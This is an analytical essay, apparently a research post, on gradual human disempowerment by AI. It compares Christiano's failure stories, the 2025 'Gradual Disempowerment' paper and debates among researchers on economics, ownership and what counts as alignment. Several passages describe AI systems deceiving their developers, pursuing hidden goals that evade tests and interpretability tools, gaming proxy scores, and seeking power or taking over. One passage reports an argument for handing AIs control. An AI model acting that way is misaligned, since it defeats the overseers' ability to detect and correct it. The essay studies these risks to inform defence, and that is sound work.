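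Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but a change in who was sending feedback may be part of the reason.

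They distinguish all this from gradual disempowerment, because you can understand your situation and act on your values while having no influence over the economy, and a powerful minister can be badly deluded. But they suggest one way the two could connect. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If those teams outcompete people working alone while producing work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, important work could drift away from what people want even though people still do part of it.

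None of these studies tested whether AI can warn a government that it is about to lose control. Personal advice is easier to act on and to check. Someone who asks whether to apologize to a sister can do it without anyone's permission and will find out within days how it went. A prime minister who asks about automating the civil service needs a majority in parliament to act and may not learn for 30 years whether the advice was good. The studies also give little reason to think that AI is making political judgment worse. Conlon and Schwardmann report that a 2025 study of four polarized political issues found that standard models had no effect on people's attitudes, although versions designed to be especially flattering or critical sometimes did.

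### Taking the risk anyway

Advice doesn't help if people understand the danger and accept it. In David Krueger's example, an honest AI offers its owners a winning successor with a 90% chance of being aligned, so they already know the risk. If refusing means certain defeat by a rival, accepting a 10% risk is reasonable for them. But if five rivals each take an independent 10% risk, there is a 41% chance that at least one builds a misaligned successor.

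Krueger also doubts that cautious leaders would last. He expects leaders who put their immediate political survival first to keep their jobs, and to feel powerful even as they hand more and more decisions to AI. One of the paper's authors described a related bargain, in which a leader stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and then gives an AI unrestricted control. Davidson replied that this story seems to involve misaligned AI, since the leader could hand over to an AI that represents the leader's interests. The author answered that the AI doesn't have to be misaligned, because people sometimes face real trade-offs between the near and distant future.

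Davidson's reply works if a loyal successor requires about the same resources as any other. If it requires far more, a selfish leader may well take the bargain, and Greenblatt's appeal to self-interest won't prevent it. Another of the 2025 paper's coauthors accepted that aligned AI might help people avoid such traps if coordination is easy, but said that if it is hard, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open."

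### How many people have to listen?

Suppose that 20 decision-makers each get good advice, and each has an independent 90% chance of heeding it. The chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A treaty that needs every one of them will probably fail, even though each of them is very likely to be sensible. The result changes a great deal if the treaty can survive a few holdouts:

| How many of the 20 have to listen | Each has a 90% chance of listening | Each has a 50% chance of listening |
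|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 12% | about 1 in a million |
| At least 18 | 68% | 0.02% |
| At least 15 | 99% | 2% |
| At least 1 | practically certain | practically certain |

A treaty designed to work with 15 members is therefore far more promising than one that needs 20. The 12% chance that all 20 leaders listen also assumes that they decide independently. If they consult similar AI systems and read the same evidence, they will tend to listen or not listen together. If they always decided alike, the chance that everyone listens would rise to 90%. Shared good judgment thus makes a treaty that needs all 20 easier to reach, although similarity is a danger among AI inspectors because they can share blind spots.

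Greenblatt's argument relies on the bottom row of the table, because keeping your own power doesn't require anyone else to be wise. A commenter used this idea to reply to Byrnes, borrowing from Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. If some people ignore good advice, they lose influence once, while those who listen can keep their share. If only 1% of people listen, humanity might end up with a hundredth of the influence it could have had. That would be a huge loss but not total disempowerment, and the people who listen could help others do the same.

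The answer in the thread was that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone cooperates. If half of the relevant leaders let their AI advisers negotiate an end to a race to cut oversight, and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. Davidson raised a similar problem in his notes. If a vote decides how humanity uses the resources of space, a wise minority loses the vote and can't use its own share wisely.

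### Acting while it still works

Davidson thinks the slowness of gradual disempowerment is a reason to worry about it less, because people will understand the problem much better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help them respond.

Slowness helps a lot if people get many equally good chances to reverse the drift. Suppose each year there is a 10% chance that advisers warn of the drift, leaders listen and their response works. Over 20 years, the chance that this happens at least once is 88%. But the 2025 account predicts that later attempts will be harder, because people lose leverage as the drift continues. If the yearly chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of at least one success over 20 years is only about 19%, and nearly all of it comes from the first few years.

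A head of government who still controls the army and the budget can act on a warning about the drift even late in the process, but most other people would have to act early, while they still have leverage. Greenblatt also expects that some people may seize power by manipulating the AI advice that others receive or denying them access to it, which would leave the public less able to notice what was happening.

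## Whether people can be comfortable and still lose control

People are less likely to act on a warning if their lives keep getting better, and in both accounts lives improve for a time. Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* that "people really will be getting richer for a while". Kulveit and colleagues describe growth and apparent prosperity that could hide a shift in economic power.

The accounts differ on how far to trust signs of prosperity. In Christiano's story, machines optimize the appearance of prosperity, so economic figures may eventually become false. In the 2025 account, the figures can be accurate and still fail to show the problem, since GDP counts spending on a datacenter that does nothing for people just as it counts spending on a hospital. Christiano's "for a while" also suggests that the enrichment ends, whereas in one version of the 2025 account people could stay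 rich indefinitely.

### Comfort, wealth, ownership and influence

Suppose a retired dentist owns a house by the sea and 2% of a shipping company that AI systems run. Her comfort is how well she lives. Her wealth is what she could sell the house and shares for, and her legal ownership is her name in the land registry and on the share register. Her influence is how much would change if she wanted something different. If the company would send the same ships to the same ports whatever she wanted, she could get richer every year without influencing it. She would still have some influence elsewhere, through her vote and how she spends her dividends.

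*Relative disempowerment* means that people keep or increase their wealth and comfort while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures are marginal within the states around them. However, these peoples lost their influence largely through conquest.

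*Absolute disempowerment*, the worse kind, means that people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. The definition includes freedoms because Kulveit and colleagues also count people who live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

### Twice the income, a tenth of the weight

Suppose an economy's output grows from 100 to 2,000, while the share that people receive and direct falls from 100% to 10%. Their income doubles to 200, but they lose control over most of the economy, because the other 1,800 goes to purposes they didn't choose.

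People might not notice much. If the economy grows by 10% a year, the whole change takes about 31 years, and over that time people's own income grows by 2.2% a year, close to what people in rich countries have long been used to.

The loss would show up wherever people have to outbid someone. Suppose everyone who directs money spends 1% of it on lobbying. People would spend 2, twice as much as before, but whoever directs the rest of the economy would spend 18. The same would happen in an auction for land.

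People with a small share of income could still have a larger share of influence, since they could still have the vote and command the army. But if most of the economy serves purposes other than theirs, the government has strong reasons to serve those purposes too.

### What labor statistics can show

Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share of US GDP at around 60% and note that it has been stable for more than a century. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel put the share going to owners of capital in the developed world at between 20% and 40% historically. Neither figure shows the collapse that the 2025 account predicts.

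Wages and labor's share would probably look much the same if a collapse were on its way. As long as some essential work still needs people, more machines make that work more valuable, just as a pile of hammers makes an extra pair of hands more valuable. Trammell therefore thinks AI could even raise labor's share until people stop being the bottleneck, after which the share would fall toward zero. In a simplified model in the 2025 paper, wages similarly rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

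Employment is no better as an early warning. In Restrepo's model, many people could keep their jobs while their pay shrank to a tiny part of the economy. Layoffs would show that machines had replaced some workers, but not who received the money or who decided how to use it. If labor's share fell from 60% to 40% and human shareholders received and controlled the difference, power would have moved from some people to others.

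### Would owning the machines be enough?

Tom Davidson argues that the income from AI work would still go to people, at least to those who own the AI systems. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition may push their pay down to their running costs. Suppose an AI worker earns $10 an hour and costs $2 to run. Companies would keep starting more copies until the pay fell close to $2, leaving the AI little to save. If AI wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Davidson accepts that this would concentrate wealth among a small number of people.

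In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge had already compared such owners to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. They were ideally placed to fund the canals and factories, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor or completely irrelevant. In many countries this happened peacefully.

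One reason is that the valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories. An aristocrat could have tried to buy a little of everything, as people do today with an index fund, but the fastest growth came from new businesses. Many of these started with a small loan and funded their growth from their own profits, so outsiders couldn't buy in.

Landlords also couldn't charge the newcomers enough rent to capture their profits, because they didn't know what a cotton mill would earn on a field. They did know what the field would yield as farmland, so they could set a rent that left a tenant farmer with almost nothing to save. Mill owners kept what they earned above the rent, and Beren expects AI agents to build up capital of their own in the same way.

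Small leaks of this kind add up. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, existing owners capture a fixed part of the new wealth and newcomers take the rest. In the next round, those newcomers count as existing owners too. The table shows how much the original owners still hold:

| Growth of the economy | Existing owners capture 99% | Existing owners capture 90% | Existing owners capture 50% |
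|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 98% | 77% | 24% |
| about 1,000-fold | 95% | 60% | 6% |
| about 1,000,000-fold | 90% | 36% | 0.3% |

Beren writes that keeping ownership of a growing economy is "essentially mathematically impossible" unless the existing owners capture everything. The first column shows that losing ownership can take an extremely long time. But Beren thinks the share owners really capture is probably below 50%, which would make the loss fast. The loss is also comfortable for the original owners, who in the middle row of the last column are left with 6% of the economy but are 58 times as rich as when they started.

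A serious weakness of the analogy is that other people displaced the aristocrats. Humanity as a whole loses out only if the newcomers are AI systems that keep what they earn. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* points out that an AI that uses real resources has to be paid for, and that under some property rules AI systems could save and eventually control most capital. Davidson sees no competitive reason to adopt such rules, because a company can have its AI earn as much as possible and still keep the profit. Beren comes close to agreeing, writing that there is "little direct economic incentive" to build independent agents when obedient ones are available, but expects independent ones to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow creep toward more autonomy.

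Beren's other argument doesn't depend on AI systems owning anything. Investors would have even less control over an AI-run company than over today's companies, so humans could irreversibly lose control long before their ownership shrinks. Investors would still receive the profits, as shareholders do today, and could spend them as they liked.

### Property needs a state

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, so people would depend more on the state once they lived on capital. Davidson asked why, given that property already depends on the state completely. Someone answered on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Even if expropriation is no more likely than before, it would do much more damage to people who live on capital.

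In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud imagined a small group of "legacy humans" who nominally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's but produce nothing and make no decisions. He doubted that anyone would respect their property rights, but he wasn't certain.

Taxing the owners to support everyone else also depends on the state. Trammell thinks this could become easier in one way, since a government would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. But capital can move abroad. If one of two countries raises its tax and investors put all their new money in the other, the second country will have twice as much capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return.

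### Most people own very little

The same exchange turned to who can buy the best investments. The person answering for Kulveit pointed out that most people in the US and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with excellent advice. Another commenter replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they favor rich people over both AI systems and everyone else. That seems right, and it makes the restrictions a better argument that power will become concentrated than that everyone will be disempowered.

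Trammell's figures support it. Private companies, which are mostly closed to small investors, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no stocks as of 2022. Even small differences in returns add up. If two people start with the same amount and one earns 10% a year while the other earns 8%, the second has two fifths as much as the first after 50 years.

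Davidson suggests that a state could give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. People would then have an income that didn't depend on new redistribution every year. But if they spend all the interest, their capital stays the same size while the economy grows. At 10% growth, their share would halve about every seven years, so the scheme would protect their comfort much better than their influence.

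*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the best case as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". Everyone lives well there, but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

### How comfort could turn into deprivation

Kulveit and colleagues expect problems to start with resources that machines also need, such as land, energy and raw materials. If AI systems can make more money from these resources than people can, their prices rise, and necessities may become unaffordable even as total output grows. Goods that need few resources could stay cheap, so a family might have unlimited entertainment in virtual worlds but be unable to pay for heating.

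Ryan Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone takes about 1% of world output, which suggests that this needn't happen. He added that turning food into energy for machines would be harder than getting energy some other way. He was answering a commenter who thought AI could do far more valuable work with the land and energy one person needs, and who worried about a period in which supporting people is still expensive.

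Greenblatt's 1% is a figure at today's prices. A rough way to see how it could change is to ignore every cost except natural resources:

cost of supporting people, as a share of output = fraction of natural resources they need × natural resources' share of all income

Trammell puts natural resources' share of world income at about 5%. If people need a fifth of those resources, supporting them costs 1% of output, the same as Greenblatt's figure. If machines bid up prices until resources account for 50% of all income, the cost rises to 10%, which is everything people earn in the earlier example, where they have a tenth of the economy. Trammell expects the resource share to stay low, perhaps for a long time, but to approach 100% if we ever fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

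New sources of energy would help, because people would then need a smaller fraction of the total. Landowners would also receive the higher rents, while tenants would only pay them. But a typical homeowner has less land than the price of the house suggests. Trammell estimates that the median US house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Greenblatt is probably right that whoever is in control would have enough resources to support people, but his argument doesn't address whether they would want to. He told the other commenter that a typical person shouldn't find his view reassuring, and he accepted that competition might destroy most of the biosphere even if people survived. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about motives. If keeping people alive and well takes a trivial share of resources, AI systems that care about them even slightly could do it, and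 could continue indefinitely if their values don't drift. Duvenaud worries that later generations of AI might see this as a waste, because the same resources could support far more virtual beings.

The main practical reason to care about relative disempowerment, even if you only care about comfort, is that people who have lost their influence depend on somebody else's goodwill to stay comfortable. While they still have influence, they could easily pass a law that reserves enough land and energy for them.

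### Is it a catastrophe if nobody suffers?

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By this definition, a catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone or make anyone poorer. Kulveit and colleagues cite Ord when they call relative disempowerment "an enormous loss of human potential", even if quality of life never falls below today's level. People could no longer direct resources toward ends they had chosen. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* makes a similar point, quoting Christiano's remark that we also "care about our fraction of influence over the future".

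Whether the potential is lost depends on what happens to the 1,800 units that people don't direct. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems spending them on calculations that no human understands, in pursuit of goals that don't matter to humans. If that is right, nine tenths of what the economy could have achieved is wasted. But if the AI systems spend the 1,800 units on curing diseases and exploring space, much of the potential is still realized, though not by people.

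Davidson makes this kind of case for handing decisions to aligned AI. He compares human decision-making in a world with aligned AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and argues that better and more competent AI could increase people's effective control over what happens to them. If a city's residents want clean air and its officials keep failing to provide it, an AI that succeeds gives the residents more of what they want.

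Some people go further and question why humans should keep most of the influence. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued that a peaceful, gradual handover is much less troubling if AI agents deserve control over the future in the way that human children do. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses Beren's example of the aristocrats, whose loss of power few people regret today, to picture humans and AI systems sharing power to their mutual benefit. This view requires AI systems to have interests that matter morally, as children do, which is far from settled.

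Another view is that self-government matters in itself, however good the decisions are. Most adults would object to a guardian who ran their lives without asking them, even one who chose their job and spouse better than they could. They would also object to a competent foreign governor running their country. On this view, the residents of Davidson's city lose something if they can no longer decide whether clean air is worth the cost, although that loss might be worth accepting if the alternative is bad enough.

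I think these views conflict more over permanent delegation than over ordinary delegation. Patients who let surgeons make decisions for them remain in charge of their lives because they can refuse the next operation. People could let AI run a health service or a power grid on the same terms, and even someone who cares a great deal about self-government could accept that. Davidson's argument is much weaker as a case for giving up the power to take decisions back, because people might be wrong about how well aligned the AI is and, unlike a ten-year-old, would not get to take over later.

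## Whether the later accounts are still about misaligned AI

Davidson's case for handing decisions to AI works only if the AI is aligned. He finds gradual disempowerment convincing mainly when the AI isn't aligned, or when a few people end up in control. If he is right, the 2025 paper offers a useful new view of older dangers but hardly adds a new danger. Readers disagree unusually sharply about this. Some find it obvious that people could lose control to well-behaved AI, while others see no problem left once developers have solved alignment.

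### Four tests

The question of whether an account is "about misaligned AI" could mean any of these:

- Intent: is some AI system not trying to do what its principal wants?
- Power: does an AI system seek power?
- Remedy: would cheap, reliable single-single alignment prevent the outcome?
- Society: do institutions stop producing what people want?

The intent and remedy tests are easy to confuse, because aligning an AI system is the obvious cure for a misaligned one. But aligned AI might also rescue people from a loss of control that no AI system started, so the fact that alignment would help doesn't show that misalignment caused the problem.

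In the table, a question mark means that people dispute the answer, and the word before it is the more plausible one.

| Account | Intent | Power | Remedy | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Part I (proxies) | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes |
| 2019, Part II (influence-seekers) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Production web | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | No? | No | For leaders, yes? For most people, no? | Yes |
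| Intelligence curse | No | No | No | Yes, for most people |
| Coup by people using obedient AI | No? | No | No | Yes, for most people |

The last column contains a yes in every row, even for a coup by ordinary generals. If a society counts as misaligned when it stops serving people, then all six accounts involve misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues use the word this way in three section titles, "Misaligned Economy", "Misaligned Culture" and "Misaligned States". This sense is too broad to distinguish the 2025 account from the older ones, so that distinction has to rest on the other three tests.

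### The disputed answers

The mechanism in Part I doesn't require AI systems to seek power, although Christiano later came to see its catastrophic versions as power-seeking. Markets could also produce power-seeking without any plan behind it. In 2022, a commenter on a classification of AI risks by Google DeepMind researchers argued that systems which deceive people in power-seeking ways will tend to make more profit, so the market will favor them. The commenter thought a catastrophe from bad proxies required fewer assumptions than one from a scheming AI. One of the researchers disagreed, and put the odds at roughly 20 to 1 in favor of explicit deception being involved if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe.

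The remedy answer for Part I has a question mark because what people ask for can be a bad proxy for what they care about, and an AI system that does what they ask won't fix that.

In the production web, the companies' hidden objectives suggest that misaligned AI is at fault, but the skipped check-ins suggest that their boards are. The companies are seeking power if their own goals drive their expansion, but not if their competitors do. Christiano and Critch disagreed about the remedy.

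The 2025 account doesn't need a disloyal AI system. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift while each system follows "the local specification of its goals", but that phrase covers two very different systems. The furniture chain's profit-gaming manager follows its instructions perfectly but is still misaligned by Christiano's definition, because the board wanted an honest business. Only the obedient manager is clearly not misaligned under the intent test.

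Whether a coup involves misaligned AI depends on who the AI's principal is. If the army's AI obeys a general's order to arrest the members of parliament, it is aligned with the general, but it has failed its principal if it is supposed to serve the state under its constitution. Better alignment techniques would let people build an army loyal to the general or one loyal to the constitution, so they wouldn't prevent the coup by themselves. They wouldn't prevent the intelligence curse either, since rulers who no longer need their citizens would welcome obedient AI.

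### Would solving alignment be enough?

Davidson first wrote that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or end in power concentration. One of the paper's authors objected that a risk doesn't have to be as likely as an AI takeover to deserve attention. Davidson agreed and limited his claim to the "most convincing" versions. He still guesses that everyone losing control despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either of the other outcomes.

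Somebody could share that guess and still take the 2025 paper very seriously. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person puts 20% on extreme power concentration, 20% on a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and 2% on everyone losing control to aligned AI. If "gradual disempowerment" means only the last of these, its probability is 2%. If the term also includes power concentration that comes from citizens losing their bargaining power (say, half of the first 20%) and misalignment catastrophes that come from growing dependence on AI (say, a quarter of the second), its probability is 17%.

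This makes published estimates hard to compare. One commenter on the paper put about 40% on something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, and about 10% on a direct takeover by a scheming AI after safety measures. The 40% includes the power concentration that Davidson counts separately, so the commenter's view may not be the reverse of his, even though it looks that way.

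Greenblatt's doubts assume that people can align each AI system with its principal at little extra cost. He agrees that people would be in trouble if they instead aligned every AI system with, say, the mission of a nonprofit, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe if infighting left AI serving a target badly at odds with humanity as a whole. The second case is close to the coauthor's sketch of a government system with muddled rules.

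Kulveit expects AI to serve institutions, so he and Greenblatt largely agree about what would happen if it did. They disagree about whether it will and whether leaders would keep it that way. One defender of the paper replied that they doubted today's AI systems are aligned with individual people at all, and that this is "not even a target anyone seriously optimizes for".

One of Greenblatt's own policy proposals suggests that a working alignment technique isn't enough to help most people. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) recommends making AI companies give third parties deep access to their models, so that other firms can align them with a variety of users. A bus driver, for example, gains little from a technique that could align an AI system with her if every system on sale serves the bus company.

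Krueger takes "alignment is solved" to mean that people *can* easily align AI systems, though they might choose not to if it reduces performance. Greenblatt's condition already includes a low alignment tax (what people give up to align a system), so this is mostly an objection to the condition. Krueger thinks it more realistic that alignment stays imperfect and people keep trading safety for performance. Another commenter put the chance of a zero alignment tax below 50%. Krueger also points out that gradual disempowerment would matter even if solving alignment would fix it, because nobody can assume that people will solve alignment.

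### How much depends on the word

In reply to Davidson, Kulveit said the debate needed a clearer definition of alignment. He offered a fairly common one: an aligned AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts among those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen with AI that is aligned in this sense. He accepts that alignment would prevent it if "aligned" means carrying out what a wiser and better informed humanity would want (*coherent extrapolated volition*).

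These standards differ greatly. An AI system that helps a tobacco company sell more cigarettes can meet the first but presumably fails the second. Joseph Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* includes a different sort of condition, that people become able to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from at least some superintelligent AI agents. This condition could be met even if only forty people enjoyed those benefits.

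Davidson and Kulveit agree about the ideal, which settles some of the dispute, but they still disagree about the lower standard. Davidson replied that if AI met the lower standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, unless the systems were resolving conflicts badly and hiding it. Someone else pointed out that AI this well aligned presumably wouldn't seek power either, so Davidson should worry less about both. His comparison makes more sense between a world where AI meets Kulveit's standard and one where it falls far short.

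A commenter then asked Kulveit whether the AI systems in Christiano's stories fall well below Kulveit's own standard. The machines that hide a Ponzi scheme do get their developers' approval, but by controlling what the developers see. If the standard requires AI to do what developers want as well as what they approve of, these machines fail it, and the 2025 account describes better-behaved AI than Christiano's stories do. If approval is enough, Kulveit's "aligned" AI includes systems that Christiano called misaligned.

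People could make the same mistake outside a comment thread. One commenter imagined a future in which existing training methods seem to solve alignment, but only superficially. AI comes to dominate the economy, and politics adjusts to exclude people. The commenter believed that real alignment would prevent this outcome. But a government in that future could look at its test results and sincerely report that it had solved alignment and was losing control anyway.

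### Does cooperation get easier as everyone gets smarter?

A better definition won't settle whether loyal AI would help people cooperate. The question came up when a commenter argued that *corrigible* AI would solve gradual disempowerment. The commenter used the word to describe a system that works as an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than like servants who carry you in a chair.

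One of the paper's authors replied, without being certain, that even fully aligned personal representatives might not solve collective problems in people's favor. The author thought this depended on whether such problems get easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together". For example, if several small states in an arms race each had a loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to be the first to make a threat they couldn't take back, or the weaker states might refuse to share power because they expected to lose out later.

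Two diplomats who both want a deal still have to divide the gains. If ending the race would save two states 100 in total, any split that gives both something leaves them better off, but the race continues if each diplomat holds out for 60. A more loyal diplomat might hold out for longer. Another commenter compared very good single-single alignment to everyone becoming a faster and smarter thinker, which would make people better at both designing agreements and getting around them. The commenter thought the agreements would probably hold.

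The coauthor also offered an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. But other people, companies and governments in the city care about their own growth, and the representatives slowly become a small and weak constituency. Companies bid huge sums for the forest. Even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

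The story shows how loyal representation can fail when the representatives are a minority. But it starts with a city full of powerful actors who don't work for any monkey, and Greenblatt asks how the AI equivalent of those actors would come about. If every AI system has a human principal, the city's growth-obsessed companies still have monkeys as owners, and a few rich monkeys end up owning the forest. For no monkeys to be in control, the companies would have to stop answering to their owners. Kulveit thinks institutions can do this, but Davidson doubts it.

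### Earlier classifications

The 2025 account would have been hard to place in the classifications that researchers were already using.

In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven stories of AI takeover by how suddenly AI capabilities increase, how many systems take over and what kind of misalignment they have. They defined a takeover as a scenario in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. That definition covers both parts of Christiano's essay and the production web, but not the obedient manager, whose goals are fine.

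Clarke and Martin also ranked some of the slow stories by how far the systems' goals are from what people want. In Part I, the systems optimize measures that cover much of what people care about. In the production web, they maximize output, and in Part II their goals are arbitrary. Clarke and Martin expected people to lose control sooner when the goals were further from what people want. Among the stories about bad measures, they also expected cruder measures to lead to more accidents along the way, because training would penalize fewer of those accidents. If that pattern extends to AI that does what its owners want, people would have the most time to react but the fewest accidents as warnings.

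In a survey from around the same time, AI safety and governance researchers judged how an existential catastrophe from AI would most likely have come about. On average, they put 49% on a sudden superintelligence or one of Christiano's two scenarios, 26% on war and misuse, and 25% on "other". Anyone worried about obedient AI presumably had to put that risk under "other".

Google DeepMind's 2022 classification was based on what goes wrong technically and how that leads to catastrophe. Developers might reward bad behavior during training, or they might reward only good behavior and still get a system that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Catastrophe could then come from a misaligned system that seeks power or from complicated interactions among systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

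That last path fits the 2025 account fairly well, but neither technical fault does. The DeepMind researchers deliberately focused on technical causes and set aside poor human decisions about how to use AI. They also noted that they had done little analysis of the path through many interacting systems.

Other classifications add a separate category for such problems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists multi-agent interactions separately from loss of control, and treats misaligned power-seeking as one kind of loss of control. In a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the computer scientist Anca Dragan puts systemic risk in a different category from misuse. A separate category keeps the problem from being overlooked, but it doesn't show whether solving alignment would also solve the problem.

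In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) sorts risks by how the harm unfolds. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that destroys humanity or its prospects. In an *accumulative* risk, smaller harms build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. For example, AI-generated propaganda might erode trust in elections while cyberattacks and job losses strain the economy. A shock that a healthier society would have survived could then bring down several institutions that depend on one another.

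Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk describes the path to catastrophe, and it applies whether or not the AI is misaligned. Part II of Christiano's essay is accumulative, because dependence on AI builds up for years before a war or a cyberattack sets off the breakdown, yet its AI systems are thoroughly misaligned. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) also describes a slow process, but one that needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. Kasirzadeh's account is therefore closer to that paper in pace than in ending.

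### Drift that makes a takeover easier

A single future could fit more than one category in these classifications, because a loss of control could begin with obedient AI and end with a misaligned system in charge. Raymond Douglas wrote that he is interested in gradual disempowerment in large part because he thinks it makes an AI takeover more likely, much as races between developers do. He added that the paper doesn't spell out this connection in much detail.

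Suppose a country lets AI run its ports, power grid and military supplies over fifteen years. The systems behave well. The people who could run a port by hand retire, and the government stops training replacements. Then a routine upgrade installs a new model with a hidden goal that its developers missed. The model starts out in control of systems that, fifteen years earlier, it could have taken over only by outwitting or overpowering thousands of port workers, engineers and soldiers.

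To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned system appears and tries to take over. If it would succeed 5% of the time while people still run the essential services, the risk of a takeover is 0.5%. If it would succeed 60% of the time once people no longer run them, the risk is 6%. In this example, drift makes a takeover twelve times as likely without changing any AI system's motives.

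The 6% risk can't be divided into a share from misalignment and a share from drift, because most of these takeovers need both causes. Solving alignment would remove all 6 points, and preventing the drift would remove 5.5. These add up to nearly twice the total risk because they count most of the same catastrophes. A society that isn't sure it can solve alignment therefore has a good reason to work on drift as well.

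Accidents could have a similar effect. One of the two people who wrote the 2021 comparison pointed out in a comment that small AI disasters can do lasting damage as well as serve as warnings. Misled politicians, failed surveillance systems and malfunctioning weapons could harm trust and institutions so badly that people become less able to stop a later takeover. This is Kasirzadeh's accumulative pattern with a misaligned AI system as the final trigger.

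A commenter on the 2025 paper argued that its story always ends in a traditional alignment failure. In the commenter's view, bureaucracies and corporations have long been taking power from people, and the failure comes at the end of that process, when the last humans are removed from the decisions. This claim is too strong if the systems that replace the last humans can still take instructions, because people could then take the decisions back. But the commenter is right that the result of the intent test can change over the course of an account. For example, a ministry that checked its AI carefully in the first year could depend on a quite different system by the fifteenth.

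Misalignment can make drift worse in turn. One of the paper's authors told Davidson that the most worrying possibility was a culture in which people come to believe in giving AI as much power as they can, as fast as they can. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition could spread that belief, but thought "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI" described the danger better. He was unsure how much to worry if the AI would never seek power. Even then, he thought it plausible that people should demand a higher standard of alignment before handing over control.

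## The research and policy each account calls for

Raising the standard of alignment is mainly a job for AI companies, while legislatures, tax authorities and statistics offices would have to keep workers and voters too important to ignore, which they have little practice doing. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### If AI motives are the cause

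Christiano's essay attributes the failure to training that keeps whatever scores well, so the most direct remedy is to change what scores well. Suppose an AI tutor trained on exam results learns to drill pupils on likely questions. Its developer could instead score it on what pupils can still do a year later, using problems the tutor has never seen. This score is much harder to game, but it provides only one round of feedback a year, while scoring the tutor every evening provides 365. The developer would probably lose to rivals that score their tutors every evening, unless schools refused to buy from those rivals.

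Some work, such as advice on whether to merge two hospitals, can't be scored well even after a long wait. Developers can pay experts to judge the reasoning behind the advice, while other AI systems point out possible flaws. This works only as long as the experts can tell real flaws from invented ones.

Developers and outside evaluators can also test for hidden goals before they give a system more responsibility, as Højmark and colleagues did for reward-seeking. How much this reduces the risk depends on what developers do with the models that fail. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden goal and a test catches 8 of them with no false alarms. If the developers discard those 8, then 2 of the remaining 92 models, or about 2%, have a hidden goal. If they instead retrain the 8 until they pass, and half of those only learn to hide the goal better, then all 100 models have passed the test and 6 of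 them have a hidden goal.

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, which could reveal a goal that doesn't show in its behavior. But developers who train against whatever an interpretability tool detects will favor models the tool can't read. They can avoid this by keeping some checks out of training, but then they have to be willing to discard an expensive model if it fails those checks.

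All of this could succeed and leave the furniture chain's obedient manager just as it was.

### If incentives are the cause

The 2025 paper's agenda starts with measurement. Kulveit and colleagues want statistics offices to count AI's share of GDP separately from labor's and capital's, because labor's share of income can't show whether people or machines decide how to spend the rest. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend unsupervised, and how complex the law has become.

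These measures are proxies too, and companies could game them. If a regulator counts decisions that a human approved, a company can pay someone to approve every recommendation without reading it. A better check might be to mix 100 deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones and count how many the approver rejects.

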